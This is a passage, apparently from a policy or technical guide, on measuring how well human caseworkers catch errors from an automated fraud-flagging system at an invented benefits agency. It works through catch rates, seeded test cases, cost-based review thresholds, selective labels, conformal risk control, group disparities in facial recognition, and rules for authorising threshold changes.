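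Reviewers with good evidence can still miss the machine's errors. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police officers judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they were, even though the officers could compare the faces themselves. Time pressure and difficult tasks both increase automation bias. An officer who has to decide while a suspect walks past has far less chance to think than a caseworker who has half an hour and can phone people, although Cigna's doctors show that office reviewers may use little of the time available.

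Reviewers also need a reason to disagree, or at least no strong reason to agree. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an explicit recommendation in only some cases. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same, so the judges weren't just learning more about the defendant. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation changes how much a judge risks by making a decision, since a judge who releases someone on official advice can point to that advice if the release goes badly.

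The same could happen to a caseworker whose screen shows "refuse". Refusing the claim is the safe choice, because paying it means taking personal responsibility for going against the system. Replacing the recommendation with a neutral description of the problem, such as "earnings don't match", might therefore raise the catch rate more than another training course would.

An agency can't assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of errors as the reviewers in these studies. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on oversight for consisting mostly of controlled studies of artificial tasks or general argument. Even recent work on public services often doesn't examine what reviewers decide. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) studied how an AI system's scores determine which outputs go to a person, but it didn't observe the reviewers' decisions, and it calls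 for tests that do.

Organisations' own assurances that they check AI outputs don't show how many errors their reviewers catch, because a reviewer can check every case and still miss most of the errors. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking.

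### What the override rate can and can't show

The figure most organisations already have is the override rate, and it is easy to misread. It depends on three quantities:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *w*

Here *e* is the share of flags that are wrong, *c* is the catch rate, and *w* is the share of correct flags that reviewers wrongly clear. At the invented agency, *e* is 0.4, *c* is assumed to be 0.7 and *w* is 0.1, so the override rate is 0.28 + 0.06, or 34%. Three different teams could produce the same rate from 1,000 flags.

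| Team | Legitimate claims cleared (of 400) | Fraudulent claims cleared (of 600) | Override rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the evidence | 280 | 60 | 34% | 70% |
| Clears claims at random | 136 | 204 | 34% | 34% |
| Trusts tidy paperwork | 40 | 300 | 34% | 10% |

The third team does worse than chance because organised fraudsters send in neat files and honest people often don't. A manager who saw only the override rate would think all three teams were performing equally well.

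Comparing the override rate with a known error rate can still expose a bad review. Each override corrects at most one error, so the catch rate can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. If the agency's caseworkers overrode only 5% of flags when 40% were wrong, they could have caught at most 12.5% of the errors. But if only 5% of the flags were wrong, a 5% override rate could mean perfect review. An override target makes no sense without the error rate, and a team can meet any target by clearing files at random.

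The error rate must be measured independently of the reviewers' decisions. DWP's measure of precision, for example, can't show whether its staff catch errors, because it counts each of their refusals as correct.

Changes in the override rate are just as hard to interpret. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. The rate of pretrial misconduct barely changed, so the judges were not using the algorithm more effectively when they followed it more closely.

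Agreement also doesn't show how much the machine influenced anyone. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. These figures are compatible because people often agree with a recommendation when they would have reached the same answer alone. Measuring the recommendation's influence requires comparing people who saw it with people who didn't.

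### Seeding the queue with known errors

The agency can measure the catch rate directly by putting cases with known answers into the ordinary queue and counting how many its caseworkers get right. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into the scans.

The test cases should be real claims that the model wrongly flagged and that later evidence settled, with names and other identifying details changed. Some can come from successful appeals, but using only those would make the test too easy, because people with clear evidence are more likely to appeal. The agency should also include errors found by rechecking random files. The mix should match the model's usual mistakes, so if half of its wrong flags come from averaged wages, about half of the seeded errors should too.

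The agency needs seeded frauds as well. Otherwise a caseworker who cleared everything would score 100%.

Reviewers must also be able to investigate a seeded case as they would a real one. If a claimant's innocence can be proved only by a weekly pay record that the caseworker has to request, somebody must be ready to answer the phone as the employer and send the record. A paper-only test would penalise reviewers for making calls, which is the habit the agency most wants to encourage. The software must also stop any decision on a seeded case from producing a real letter or payment.

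Staff should know that the agency seeds the queue with test cases, but not which cases they are. If the testing were secret, staff would find out, and that would damage trust. Knowing about the tests may make caseworkers somewhat more careful, so the measured catch rate could be slightly too high. Permanent seeding avoids this problem because the extra care becomes part of normal work.

Suppose the agency seeds 50 wrong flags and 50 frauds over three months. Adding all 100 in one month would take up most of the reviewers' spare time and lengthen the queue for real claimants. If the reviewers clear 35 of the 50 wrong flags, the measured catch rate is 70%.

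With only 50 cases, luck could easily have moved that figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way of showing the uncertainty in a proportion, runs between

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

where *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.70 and *n* = 50, the centre is 68.6% and the margin is 12.3 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 56% to 81%. Applied to the agency's 400 wrong flags, that means somewhere between 76 and 176 people wrongly refused each month.

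Seeding four times as many cases would roughly halve the width of the interval. If the caseworkers caught 140 of 200, the interval would be about 63% to 76%. Individual caseworkers' scores are much less certain. A caseworker who caught 7 of 10 could have a true catch rate from 40% to 89%, so the agency shouldn't rank its staff or set their pay based on a few months of seeded cases.

The formula accounts only for chance variation. It can't correct for seeded errors that are easier to catch than real ones, and it treats the 50 results as independent. If one of the five caseworkers missed nearly all the seeded errors and the others missed very few, the true uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives.

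### Blind second review and time per case

Seeded cases test reviewers on errors the agency already knows about. To find other errors, the agency can have a second caseworker decide a random sample of real flagged cases without seeing the score or the first decision. The sample should include both refusals and clearances, because each group contains a different kind of mistake.

Suppose the caseworkers refuse 660 flagged claims and clear 340 in a month. The agency rechecks 100 of each and finds that 18 of the sampled refusals were wrong and 82 of the sampled clearances were right. Scaled up to the full month, that is about 119 wrong refusals and 279 correct clearances, so the catch rate is 279 ÷ (279 + 119), or 70%. In total, about 398 of the 1,000 flags were wrong, an error rate that doesn't depend on the first caseworkers' judgment.

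This works only if the second decision is more accurate than the first, or at least is wrong in different cases. Otherwise the agency will find too few errors. A senior caseworker should use fresh evidence from the employer or the claimant to settle every disagreement and to check some cases where the two decisions agreed. The second reviewers should also get seeded cases, since nobody has shown that they are any better than the first.

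Time per case is easier to collect than either measure, but it needs more care. The software should record how long the caseworker actively worked on the file, which documents they opened and whether they contacted anyone. If a caseworker decides in less time than it takes to open the wage record, they didn't base the decision on that record. Long times prove much less, because a file can stay open while the caseworker is away.

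The agency can learn more from review times by comparing them with the seeded results. If caseworkers catch most of the seeded errors in the morning but few late on a busy day, when they spend half as long on each case, the workload is probably the cause. The comparison is fair only if the software assigns the seeded cases at random, because otherwise the easy ones might end up in the mornings.

### When the catch rate is too low

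An agency should decide what counts as too low before it sees the result. One benchmark is to ask whether the gate does less harm than simply paying every flagged claim. Suppose the agency considers a wrong refusal three times as harmful as paying a fraudulent claim. Paying all 1,000 flags would do 600 units of harm, one for each fraud. With the gate, the harm is

400 × (1 − *c*) × 3 + 600 × *w*.

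If caseworkers wrongly clear 10% of the frauds, human review does less harm than paying everyone the agency flagged only when caseworkers catch more than 55% of the machine's errors. This comparison leaves out staff time and the extra fraud that such a payment policy would attract.

On this benchmark, 35 catches out of 50 is just enough to pass, because the interval begins at 56%. With 34, it would begin at 54%. The share of frauds wrongly cleared is also uncertain. If caseworkers cleared 5 of the 50 seeded frauds, the interval for that 10% would run from about 4% to 21%, and at 21% the gate would need a catch rate of about 61% to pass. A cautious agency would keep seeding cases before declaring the gate good enough.

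If the rate is too low, the agency should look at which errors the caseworkers missed. When nearly everyone misses the same kind of error, the file probably lacks the evidence that would reveal it, and the agency should obtain weekly pay records or stop flagging people on quarterly totals. When caseworkers miss errors mainly because they rush, they need fewer files each. Sometimes the notes show that a caseworker saw the problem and refused the claim anyway, which suggests pressure from managers or from the wording on the screen.

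The agency can test a change to the screen by randomly showing the score on some files and hiding it on others, much as *Better Together?* did with children's risk scores. It can then compare the results on seeded cases. It should also track the seeded frauds, because a higher catch rate is not an improvement if caseworkers are just clearing more files of every kind.

While it looks for a remedy, the agency should stop refusing claims based on the kind of evidence its caseworkers misjudge. It should also recheck past refusals that relied on such evidence, without waiting for people to appeal, as Michigan eventually did. If repeated attempts fail to raise the catch rate to the minimum, the agency should follow Green's advice and stop using the model for that decision.

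## Setting a threshold and calculating what a change would do

The catch rate also affects where the threshold should be, because sending a claim to a caseworker is worthwhile only if the caseworker will probably decide it better than the system would. An agency can calculate when a review is worthwhile from the probability of fraud, the cost of a review and the cost of each kind of mistake.

### The cost rule

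The method comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, correct readings and rejections (characters the machine leaves unidentified), and looked for the rule with the best overall result. In the simplest version of what became known as Chow's rule, each error has a penalty of 1 and each rejection has a penalty of *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that the machine then outputs yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − *c*, outputs no when it is below *c*, and rejects the cases in between. If *c* is 0.2, it rejects every case where the probability of yes is from 20% to 80%.

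The invented agency's two kinds of error don't cost the same. Suppose that suspending a legitimate claim does £5,000 worth of harm, paying a fraudulent one loses £2,000 and a review costs £100. Suppose also, for now, that reviewers never make mistakes. If *p* is the probability that a claim is fraudulent, the agency's options have these costs:

| Option | If the claim is fraudulent | If it is legitimate | Expected cost |
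|---|---|---|---|
| Pay automatically | £2,000 | £0 | 2,000*p* |
| Suspend automatically | £0 | £5,000 | 5,000(1 − *p*) |
| Perfect review | £100 | £100 | 100 |

Paying automatically is cheapest when *p* is below 5%, because 2,000*p* is then less than 100. Suspending automatically is cheapest when *p* is above 98%, because 5,000(1 − *p*) is then less than 100. Between 5% and 98%, review is cheapest. This range is wide because a review costs far less than either mistake.

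If the agency had no reviewers, it would use a single threshold of 5,000 ÷ 7,000, or about 71%, paying claims that score below it and suspending those above it. Many programs instead default to 50%. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a page in the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that this default is probably not the best choice.

A mandatory gate removes the upper threshold, because no score is then high enough to suspend a claim without a caseworker. If reviewers made no mistakes, the gate would cost very little, because automatically suspending a claim that scores above 98% would save at most £100.

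### What belongs in the cost table

The costs don't have to be money that the agency pays. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives wasted time and the severity of an illness as other examples. But all the costs need to be measured from the same starting point. Elkan criticises a cost table published with a well-known set of German credit data, in which refusing a good customer costs 1, lending to a bad one costs 5, and correct decisions cost nothing. Refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same amount of money whether or not the applicant would have repaid it, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. The bank's profit belongs in the table as a gain from lending to good customers.

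The invented agency could easily make a more damaging mistake of this kind. Suppose an official records £2,000 lost for each fraud paid and also £2,000 saved for each fraud stopped, which counts the same money twice. The effective cost of paying a fraud becomes £4,000, and the lower threshold falls from 5% to 2.5%. Caseworkers would then review many claims that the agency should pay without review.

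Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's card-fraud example, approving a fraudulent purchase costs the bank the amount of the purchase, so it can be rational to refuse a large purchase that is probably genuine. For the agency, a £100 review that always detects fraud would be justified for a £500 claim only if the probability of fraud was above 20%. A single threshold for all claims is simpler to explain, but it sends too many small claims to caseworkers and too few large ones.

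The thresholds of 5% and 98% are probabilities, but the agency's score isn't. Elkan discusses models that rank cases in roughly the right order but give probability estimates that are too extreme. He advises keeping the ranking and using real cases to find which score corresponds to the probability the cost rule requires.

### When reviewers make mistakes

With the catch rate of 70% assumed earlier, reviewers uphold 30% of the wrong flags. They also clear 10% of the frauds. A review of a legitimate claim therefore costs 100 + 0.3 × 5,000, or £1,600 on average, and a review of a fraudulent claim costs 100 + 0.1 × 2,000, or £300. The expected cost of a review is

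1,600(1 − *p*) + 300*p* = 1,600 − 1,300*p*.

Review now costs less than automatic payment only when *p* is above 1,600 ÷ 3,300, or about 48%, and less than automatic suspension only when *p* is below 3,400 ÷ 3,700, or about 92%. The reviewers' mistakes have narrowed the band from 5%–98% to 48%–92%.

| Probability of fraud | Pay | Suspend | Review by these caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | £400 | £4,000 | £1,340 |
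| 60% | £1,200 | £2,000 | £820 |
| 95% | £1,900 | £250 | £365 |

Most of the change is at the lower end. When most claims are legitimate, a reviewer has many chances to suspend someone wrongly and few chances to stop a fraud. If only 20% of claims are fraudulent, it's cheaper to pay every claim than to have these caseworkers review them.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows the same effect in a simulation. A model used weather and river data to predict the days when part of the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon, and a rule sent the riskier predictions to a simulated expert. The model was right about 93% of the time on the days sent to the expert, so an expert who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%. An expert who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. When the expert was right only 70%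 of the time, the researchers could lower the cost by accounting for this and sending fewer days for review. The simulated experts made mistakes at random, but real reviewers probably make more on hard cases.

An agency that applies the cost rule without measuring its reviewers' performance will almost always send them too many cases. The formula for perfect review reasonably describes what a threshold could achieve after the agency has fixed its review step, but it is a poor guide to what the agency should do before then.

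### The case for a gate above 92%

Of 100 claims with a 95% probability of fraud, an average of five are legitimate. If the agency suspends all 100 automatically, it harms five legitimate claimants, at a cost of £25,000. If caseworkers review the claims first, they wrongly suspend an average of 1.5 legitimate claims (£7,500) and pay 9.5 fraudulent ones (£19,000), and the reviews cost £10,000. The total is £36,500, or £115 more per claim than automatic suspension.

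At this level, the agency's caseworkers don't make better decisions overall, so the agency has to defend a mandatory gate for these claims on other grounds, and there are some good ones.

One is that the 95% may be wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and rejections when the probability estimates contain errors, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that the true probabilities are usually unknown in real problems. If the real share of fraud among these claims is 85%, automatic suspension costs £750 a claim and review costs £495, so review is cheaper after all. The agency would need many audits to rule out a share below the 92% limit. If it checked 100 of the claims and found 95 frauds, the 95% interval would run from about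 89% to 98%, which still includes values below that limit.

More audits could settle that doubt, and they may be a better use of resources than developing a more elaborate score. Yu and colleagues compared Chow's rule, applied to their model's own well-calibrated probabilities, with a more elaborate estimate of when the model would be wrong. The elaborate estimate ranked the model's errors slightly better but led to more reviews and a higher total cost, equivalent to 0.567 reviews a day compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule.

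The cost table may also leave out some of the harm. At a 95% probability of fraud, the gate becomes cheaper once a wrongful suspension costs more than about £8,300, and an eviction could easily cost more than that. The table treats every claim separately, although a single fault, such as incorrect data from a wage feed, can make an automatic system suspend hundreds of honest people at once.

The last argument is about rights. A legal duty to have a person decide applies regardless of cost, and even without one, someone about to lose their income can reasonably expect another person to consider their case first. Better audits would not weaken this argument. But a claimant gains little from a review that lasts a few seconds. The agency should be open about what the gate costs, and it can reduce that cost by improving the reviews. If caseworkers caught 90% of the wrong flags and cleared only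 5% of the frauds, review would be the cheapest option up to about 96%.

### Moving the threshold from 90 to 80

Suppose a manager at the agency proposes lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 to catch more fraud. The changed cases are the claims that would be treated differently. Here, they are the claims scoring from 80 to 89, which the agency now pays automatically.

| | Flagged at 90 | Changed cases | Flagged at 80 |
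|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 600 | 450 | 1,050 |
| Legitimate | 400 | 1,550 | 1,950 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Share fraudulent | 60% | 22.5% | 35% |

The manager could truthfully report that the agency would flag 75% more fraud. But more than three-quarters of the extra flagged claims would be legitimate, and the same five caseworkers would have 12 minutes for each claim instead of 36.

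At the new threshold, caseworkers review 2,000 cases before payment that the agency pays without review at the old one. These include 450 frauds that cost the agency £900,000 a month.

| Treatment of the 2,000 changed cases | Reviews | Frauds paid | Wrongful suspensions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic payment | £0 | £900,000 | £0 | £900,000 |
| Review by the agency's caseworkers | £200,000 | £90,000 | £2,325,000 | £2,615,000 |
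| Perfect review | £200,000 | £0 | £0 | £200,000 |

With the agency's caseworkers, the change costs about £1.7 million more a month. They stop 405 additional frauds but wrongly suspend 465 additional people. With perfect reviewers, the same change would save £700,000. Whether the manager's proposal is a good one therefore depends on the quality of the review, even when the model and the claims stay the same. To break even on these 2,000 claims, caseworkers who still clear 10% of the frauds would need a catch rate of about 92%.

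The result also depends on what a wrongful suspension costs. The change would pay for itself if that cost were below about £1,300.

The cost of the change with these reviewers is

*n* × (1,600 − 3,300*q*),

where *n* is the number of changed cases and *q* is the share of them that are fraudulent. The 1,000 claims that the agency already reviews don't appear in the formula, because the agency would review them at either threshold. Including them in an average can hide a bad decision.

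For example, suppose the manager proposes a smaller move, from 90 to 88, which adds 300 claims. Of these, 120, or 40%, are fraudulent, which is below the 48% at which review becomes worthwhile, so reviewing them would reduce the agency's saving by £84,000. This loss is easy to miss in the totals. The agency would flag 1,300 claims, of which 55% are fraudulent, and reviewing them all would cost £296,000 less than paying them all. But reviewing only the original 1,000 claims saves £380,000.

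The same reasoning applies to the claims just above the current threshold. If 40% of the claims scoring 88 or 89 are fraudulent, the share at 90 may not be much higher, and the agency might do better to raise its threshold slightly. It should calculate the share of fraud in each narrow band of scores, because even the 22.5% figure is an average. Yu and colleagues prove that when reviewers' time is limited, the best policy is to review the cases with the largest expected saving first, so each additional case is expected to save less than the one before.

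All of this assumes that caseworkers would be as accurate with 12 minutes per claim as with 36, which is unlikely. Giving each of the 3,000 claims half an hour would take at least 12 or 13 caseworkers. If the agency hired nobody, it would avoid most of the £200,000 for extra reviews, but the original 1,000 claims would also get less attention. If the catch rate on those claims fell from 70% to 50%, caseworkers would wrongly suspend 80 more people, at a cost of £400,000. A fair calculation has to include that cost.

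### How a change affects different groups

A change that looks acceptable for claimants as a whole can harm one group much more than others. Suppose self-employed people make up a tenth of the agency's legitimate claimants but account for 450 of the 1,550 legitimate claims among the changed cases, because their incomes fluctuate. If caseworkers had the same catch rate for everyone, they would wrongly suspend 135 of the 9,800 self-employed claimants, or 1.4%, and 330 of the 88,200 others, or 0.4%. The real difference would probably be larger, since irregular earnings are harder to check.

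British police have faced this problem with a facial recognition system that compares pictures of unknown suspects with about 19 million photographs taken in custody. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the system at two thresholds, using volunteers' photographs and a smaller database of about 180,000 images. At 0.9, no search for someone who wasn't in the database produced a false match. At 0.8, the share of such searches with a false match varied greatly:

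| Person in the picture | Searches with a false match at 0.8 |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

There were no false matches at 0.9, so all of these errors come from the changed cases. Lowering the threshold creates almost no false matches for white people but a great many for Black women, a difference that an overall rate would have hidden.

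The higher threshold also produced a disparity, this time in correct matches. When the person was in the database, the system put the right photograph first in 99.9% of searches with no threshold and in 91.9% at 0.9. At 0.9, it found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. Essex Police (2026) describes this trade-off in live facial recognition, where a lower threshold increases the risk of false matches but may reduce bias in correct ones. An organisation that checks only one kind of error can therefore reduce one disparity while increasing another.

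Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had reduced the share of searches that produced potential matches from 56% to 14%.

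The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month, so a difference of 42 percentage points would affect roughly 10,500 of them. Judging the decision requires knowing how many of those searches had found the right person and how many had produced only lookalikes. The laboratory's test can't show this, because its photographs were mostly clear and police often search with CCTV images. The fall in the number of leads doesn't show it either, because a lead to the wrong person is worse than no lead.

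The Home Office points out that trained staff check every potential match and that police must look for further evidence before acting. These checks protect people only when staff catch the false matches, and the officers in the London study that Green cites accepted far too many matches as correct. The Home Office has also bought a new algorithm, which it says police can use at settings with no significant difference between groups.

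Sending uncertain cases to a person may not protect the groups a model serves badly, though organisations sometimes assume it will. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five image and text datasets. They let each model answer only when its confidence reached a threshold, which they raised step by step. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets, but accuracy for the groups where it was lowest improved less or even fell.

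In one task, a model judged how the meanings of two sentences were related. When it answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-performing group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, widening the gap between them from 12 points to 20. In another task, a model judged hair colour from photographs, and accuracy for the worst-performing group fell as the model became more selective.

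A model can be confident for a bad reason. Patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a model that reads X-rays may learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It will then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, the ones who may still need treatment, so a confidence threshold won't send them to a doctor. In the same way, if the agency automatically suspended claims above some score, the legitimate claimants who suffered might come mainly from a group whose ordinary behaviour the model had learned to treat as a sign of fraud.

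Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy. When they trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before setting any threshold, being more selective improved accuracy for all the groups. Training models this way requires knowing which group each person in the training data belongs to, and many agencies don't collect that information or may not use it.

### Replaying past cases

The agency can first test a change by applying the current and proposed thresholds to claims it has already handled. If it kept the scores, it can list every claim from the past year that would have been treated differently, count them by month, and check which groups they came from and whether the queue would have overflowed in a busy week. It should use the original scores, because a newer version of the model may have been trained on those same claims, which would make it look better than it is.

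A replay gives reliable workload numbers, but it can't show by itself whether the change would be an improvement. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) proves a version of this for a system that must choose between two ways of deciding which cases are safe to automate. The proof describes two hypothetical situations with identical scores and the same overall accuracy. Switching methods improves the results in one and worsens them in the other. No calculation based only on the scores can tell the two situations apart, so someone has to check which answers were right.

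The agency needs information about claims scoring from 80 to 89, but its caseworkers have never examined any. Without an assumption about how many were frauds, the formula for the change could give any result from £3.2 million a month worse to £3.4 million a month better.

### Missing outcomes

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) notes that the data for judging a new system come from the decision system one wants to improve. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces a related problem in medicine back to the 1980s. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients who already look ill, estimates of how well a cheaper test works can be wrong. Child protection agencies have this problem too, because they usually learn what was happening in a family only if they investigate.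 *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) reports that, in simulations of that situation, methods that learned from outcomes did worse when the outcomes of uninvestigated cases were missing.

A common response is to estimate the missing outcomes. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes a lending method called reject inference, which uses the records of applicants who got loans to predict how similar applicants who were rejected would have behaved. The agency could similarly measure how the share of fraud falls as scores drop from 99 to 90, then extrapolate that trend down to 80.

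*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that making such an estimate precise requires two strong assumptions. First, among cases with the same recorded details, whether a case was checked must be unrelated to its outcome. That fails if, for example, an official chose cases because of something suspicious in a phone call. Second, every kind of case must have had some chance of being checked. Without these assumptions, the data generally support only a range of possible answers.

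A strict threshold violates the second condition, since a claim that scored 85 had no chance of review. Extending the line from 90 down to 80 therefore requires guessing its shape, and the guess could be badly wrong if, say, most claims above 90 involve false identities and most claims in the 80s involve undeclared earnings.

The safer solution is to check a random sample of the changed cases. If the agency examined 200 claims scoring from 80 to 89 and found 45 frauds, it would estimate that 22.5% of such claims are fraudulent, with a 95% interval from about 17% to 29%. That is enough to decide, because the whole interval is below the 48% that the agency's current caseworkers would need and above the 5% that perfect ones would need. At half an hour each, the 200 reviews would take 100 hours, which is all the spare time the five caseworkers have in a month, so the agency should spread the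 reviews over several months.

Ordinary reviews aren't accurate enough for this purpose. If the caseworkers made their usual mistakes on the sample, they would label about 40 of the 45 frauds and 46 or 47 of the 155 legitimate claims as fraudulent. The measured fraud rate would be about 43%, nearly double the true rate, and the manager's proposal would look close to breaking even. A senior caseworker should settle these cases, as in the blind second reviews.

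### A trial without effect

The agency can learn more from the same sample by running a trial in which the new threshold doesn't affect anyone's payments. It pays the sampled claims as usual but mixes them into the ordinary queue, as it does with seeded test cases, and records the caseworkers' decisions without carrying them out. If the senior caseworker confirms a fraud, the agency can open a normal case against that claimant.

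This shows how often caseworkers would have wrongly suspended someone in this range of scores. Their catch rate may well differ from the 70% on claims scoring above 90, because the errors are different. The agency can also test the effect of the heavier workload by allowing 12 minutes per claim for a randomly chosen half of the sample and 36 minutes for the rest. If the catch rate is much lower at 12 minutes, the agency will know before any claimant loses money.

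Some effects, such as appeals and fraudsters adapting to the new threshold, will appear only after a real change. A sensible next step after a successful trial would be to apply the new threshold to a random tenth of the changed cases for a few months, with the gate in place, and compare the results with the other nine-tenths.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Conformal risk control chooses a threshold that keeps a particular kind of error below a set level on average. The method, described by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) in *Conformal Risk Control*, starts with a sample of cases whose true outcomes are known. It measures the average loss in the sample at each possible threshold, adds a small correction because the sample is limited, and picks the least cautious threshold that still meets the target.

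Suppose the agency wants no more than 1% of all claims to be frauds that it pays automatically. It takes a random sample of *n* claims, finds out which are fraudulent and picks the highest threshold at which

(missed frauds in the sample + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ 0.01.

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the next claim being a missed fraud. With 1,999 claims in the sample, the agency can accept at most 19 missed frauds. At a threshold of 90, it would expect about 28, since 1.4% of all claims are frauds that score below 90. At 80, it would expect 19. The method would therefore give a threshold of around 80, the change that costs £1.7 million a month with the agency's present caseworkers.

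The method correctly controls the loss that the agency chose, but that loss ignores wrongful suspensions. An official could therefore truthfully describe the new threshold as statistically guaranteed even if it did more harm than the old one.

The agency can't fix this simply by using total cost as the loss. The proof requires that a more cautious setting never increases the loss for any case. Missed fraud meets that condition because a lower threshold can only send more frauds to review, but total cost doesn't, because lowering the threshold also creates wrongful suspensions. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the average loss can come close to the worst possible value, whatever the target was.

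The suggested repair is to replace the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but it is useful only when the loss almost meets the condition already. The agency's most cautious setting would be to review every claim. With its present caseworkers, that would cost an average of £1,574 a claim, compared with about £36 now. The repaired loss could never be lower than £1,574, so it would not help the agency choose between 80 and 90.

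Newer work offers alternatives to that repair. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares it with a less pessimistic version, which applies the worst-case step to the average loss instead of to each case. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) argues that the proof's key requirement is stability, which roughly means that adding one more case to the sample barely changes the result. An agency with a large sample and a smooth cost curve might meet that requirement, but it would have to show that it did.

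Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over many possible samples and future cases, not to a particular claimant or group, or to the one sample the agency happened to draw. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues used a model that marks growths in images of the gut and set a target of missing no more than 10% of the affected area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed an average of 9.87%, consistent with the theory. But the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have missed more than 10%.

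The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also states the other main assumption, that the sample and the future cases are exchangeable, meaning that, statistically, the next case could just as well have been in the sample. Neither a sample of claims that caseworkers chose to review nor a random sample from before a change in the benefit rules would meet this assumption. Fraud is particularly difficult because the people committing it change their methods when the old ones stop working. Angelopoulos and colleagues can correct for some changes, such as a known increase in the share of young claimants. The correction requires that claimants with the same details are still as likely as before to commit fraud, which is no longer true when a new kind of fraud appears.

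Yu and colleagues tested a threshold on unfamiliar cases by applying their river model to ten other measuring stations, where its error rate ranged from 34% to 83%. A check that compared each day's data with the training data marked every day at every station as unfamiliar and sent it for review. If reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time, reviewing every day was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations. The invented agency could use a similar check if it took over claims from another region, but it would need enough caseworkers to review nearly every claim until it had new outcomes to set a threshold from.

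## Authorising a threshold change

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 would cost the invented agency about £1.7 million more a month with its present caseworkers, yet typing in the new number would take a few seconds. The agency therefore needs rules on who may change a threshold, what they have to show first and how long the change lasts. The rules should cover more than the number, because an agency can change which cases a person sees without changing the threshold.

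### What counts as a change

The safest definition of a threshold change covers anything that alters which cases the system decides by itself, which go to a human reviewer, or what happens to people while they wait.

Retraining the model is the easiest change to overlook. Suppose the new version ranks claims in the same order as the old one but scores them higher, so all claims that used to score 80 to 89 now score at least 90. Nobody has edited the threshold, but the agency now flags 3,000 claims a month instead of 1,000, as if the manager had lowered the threshold to 80.

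The agency could pick a new threshold that flags 1,000 claims again, but retraining usually changes the ranking of claims too. If both versions of the model flag only 700 of the same claims, 300 claimants whom the old version would not have flagged now face a review, and 300 others no longer do. The agency should run both versions on the same month's claims and examine the 600 changed cases as carefully as it would if someone had edited the threshold directly.

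The problem is easier to see when a model is replaced with another company's product. British police search their national database of custody photographs with an algorithm that the National Physical Laboratory tested at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9. The laboratory's report on the planned replacement discusses thresholds of 3052 and 3981 (National Physical Laboratory, 2025), so nobody is likely to copy 0.8 into the new system by mistake. That mistake is easier to make with a retrained model that still scores claims from 0 to 100, because the old threshold still looks right.

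An agency can also redefine the critical tier. If it reclassified a two-week suspension as a minor administrative step, its software could suspend everyone who scored 90 or more before a caseworker reviewed their cases.

A cap on flags acts as a moving threshold. If the agency sends caseworkers only the 800 highest-scoring claims each month, the effective threshold is the score of the 800th claim. That threshold rises in months with more fraud, when the agency most needs more reviews. U.S. Bank capped the number of its money-laundering alerts to suit its staffing.

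Finally, a supplier can change a threshold by changing the software's default. According to ID Tech, London's Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.6 for live facial recognition, the default in its NeoFace software. Independent tests supported that setting. But if an organisation relies on the default, a software update may change its threshold, so it should lock its own setting and treat any new default as a request for a change.

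### Who asks, who approves and who makes the change

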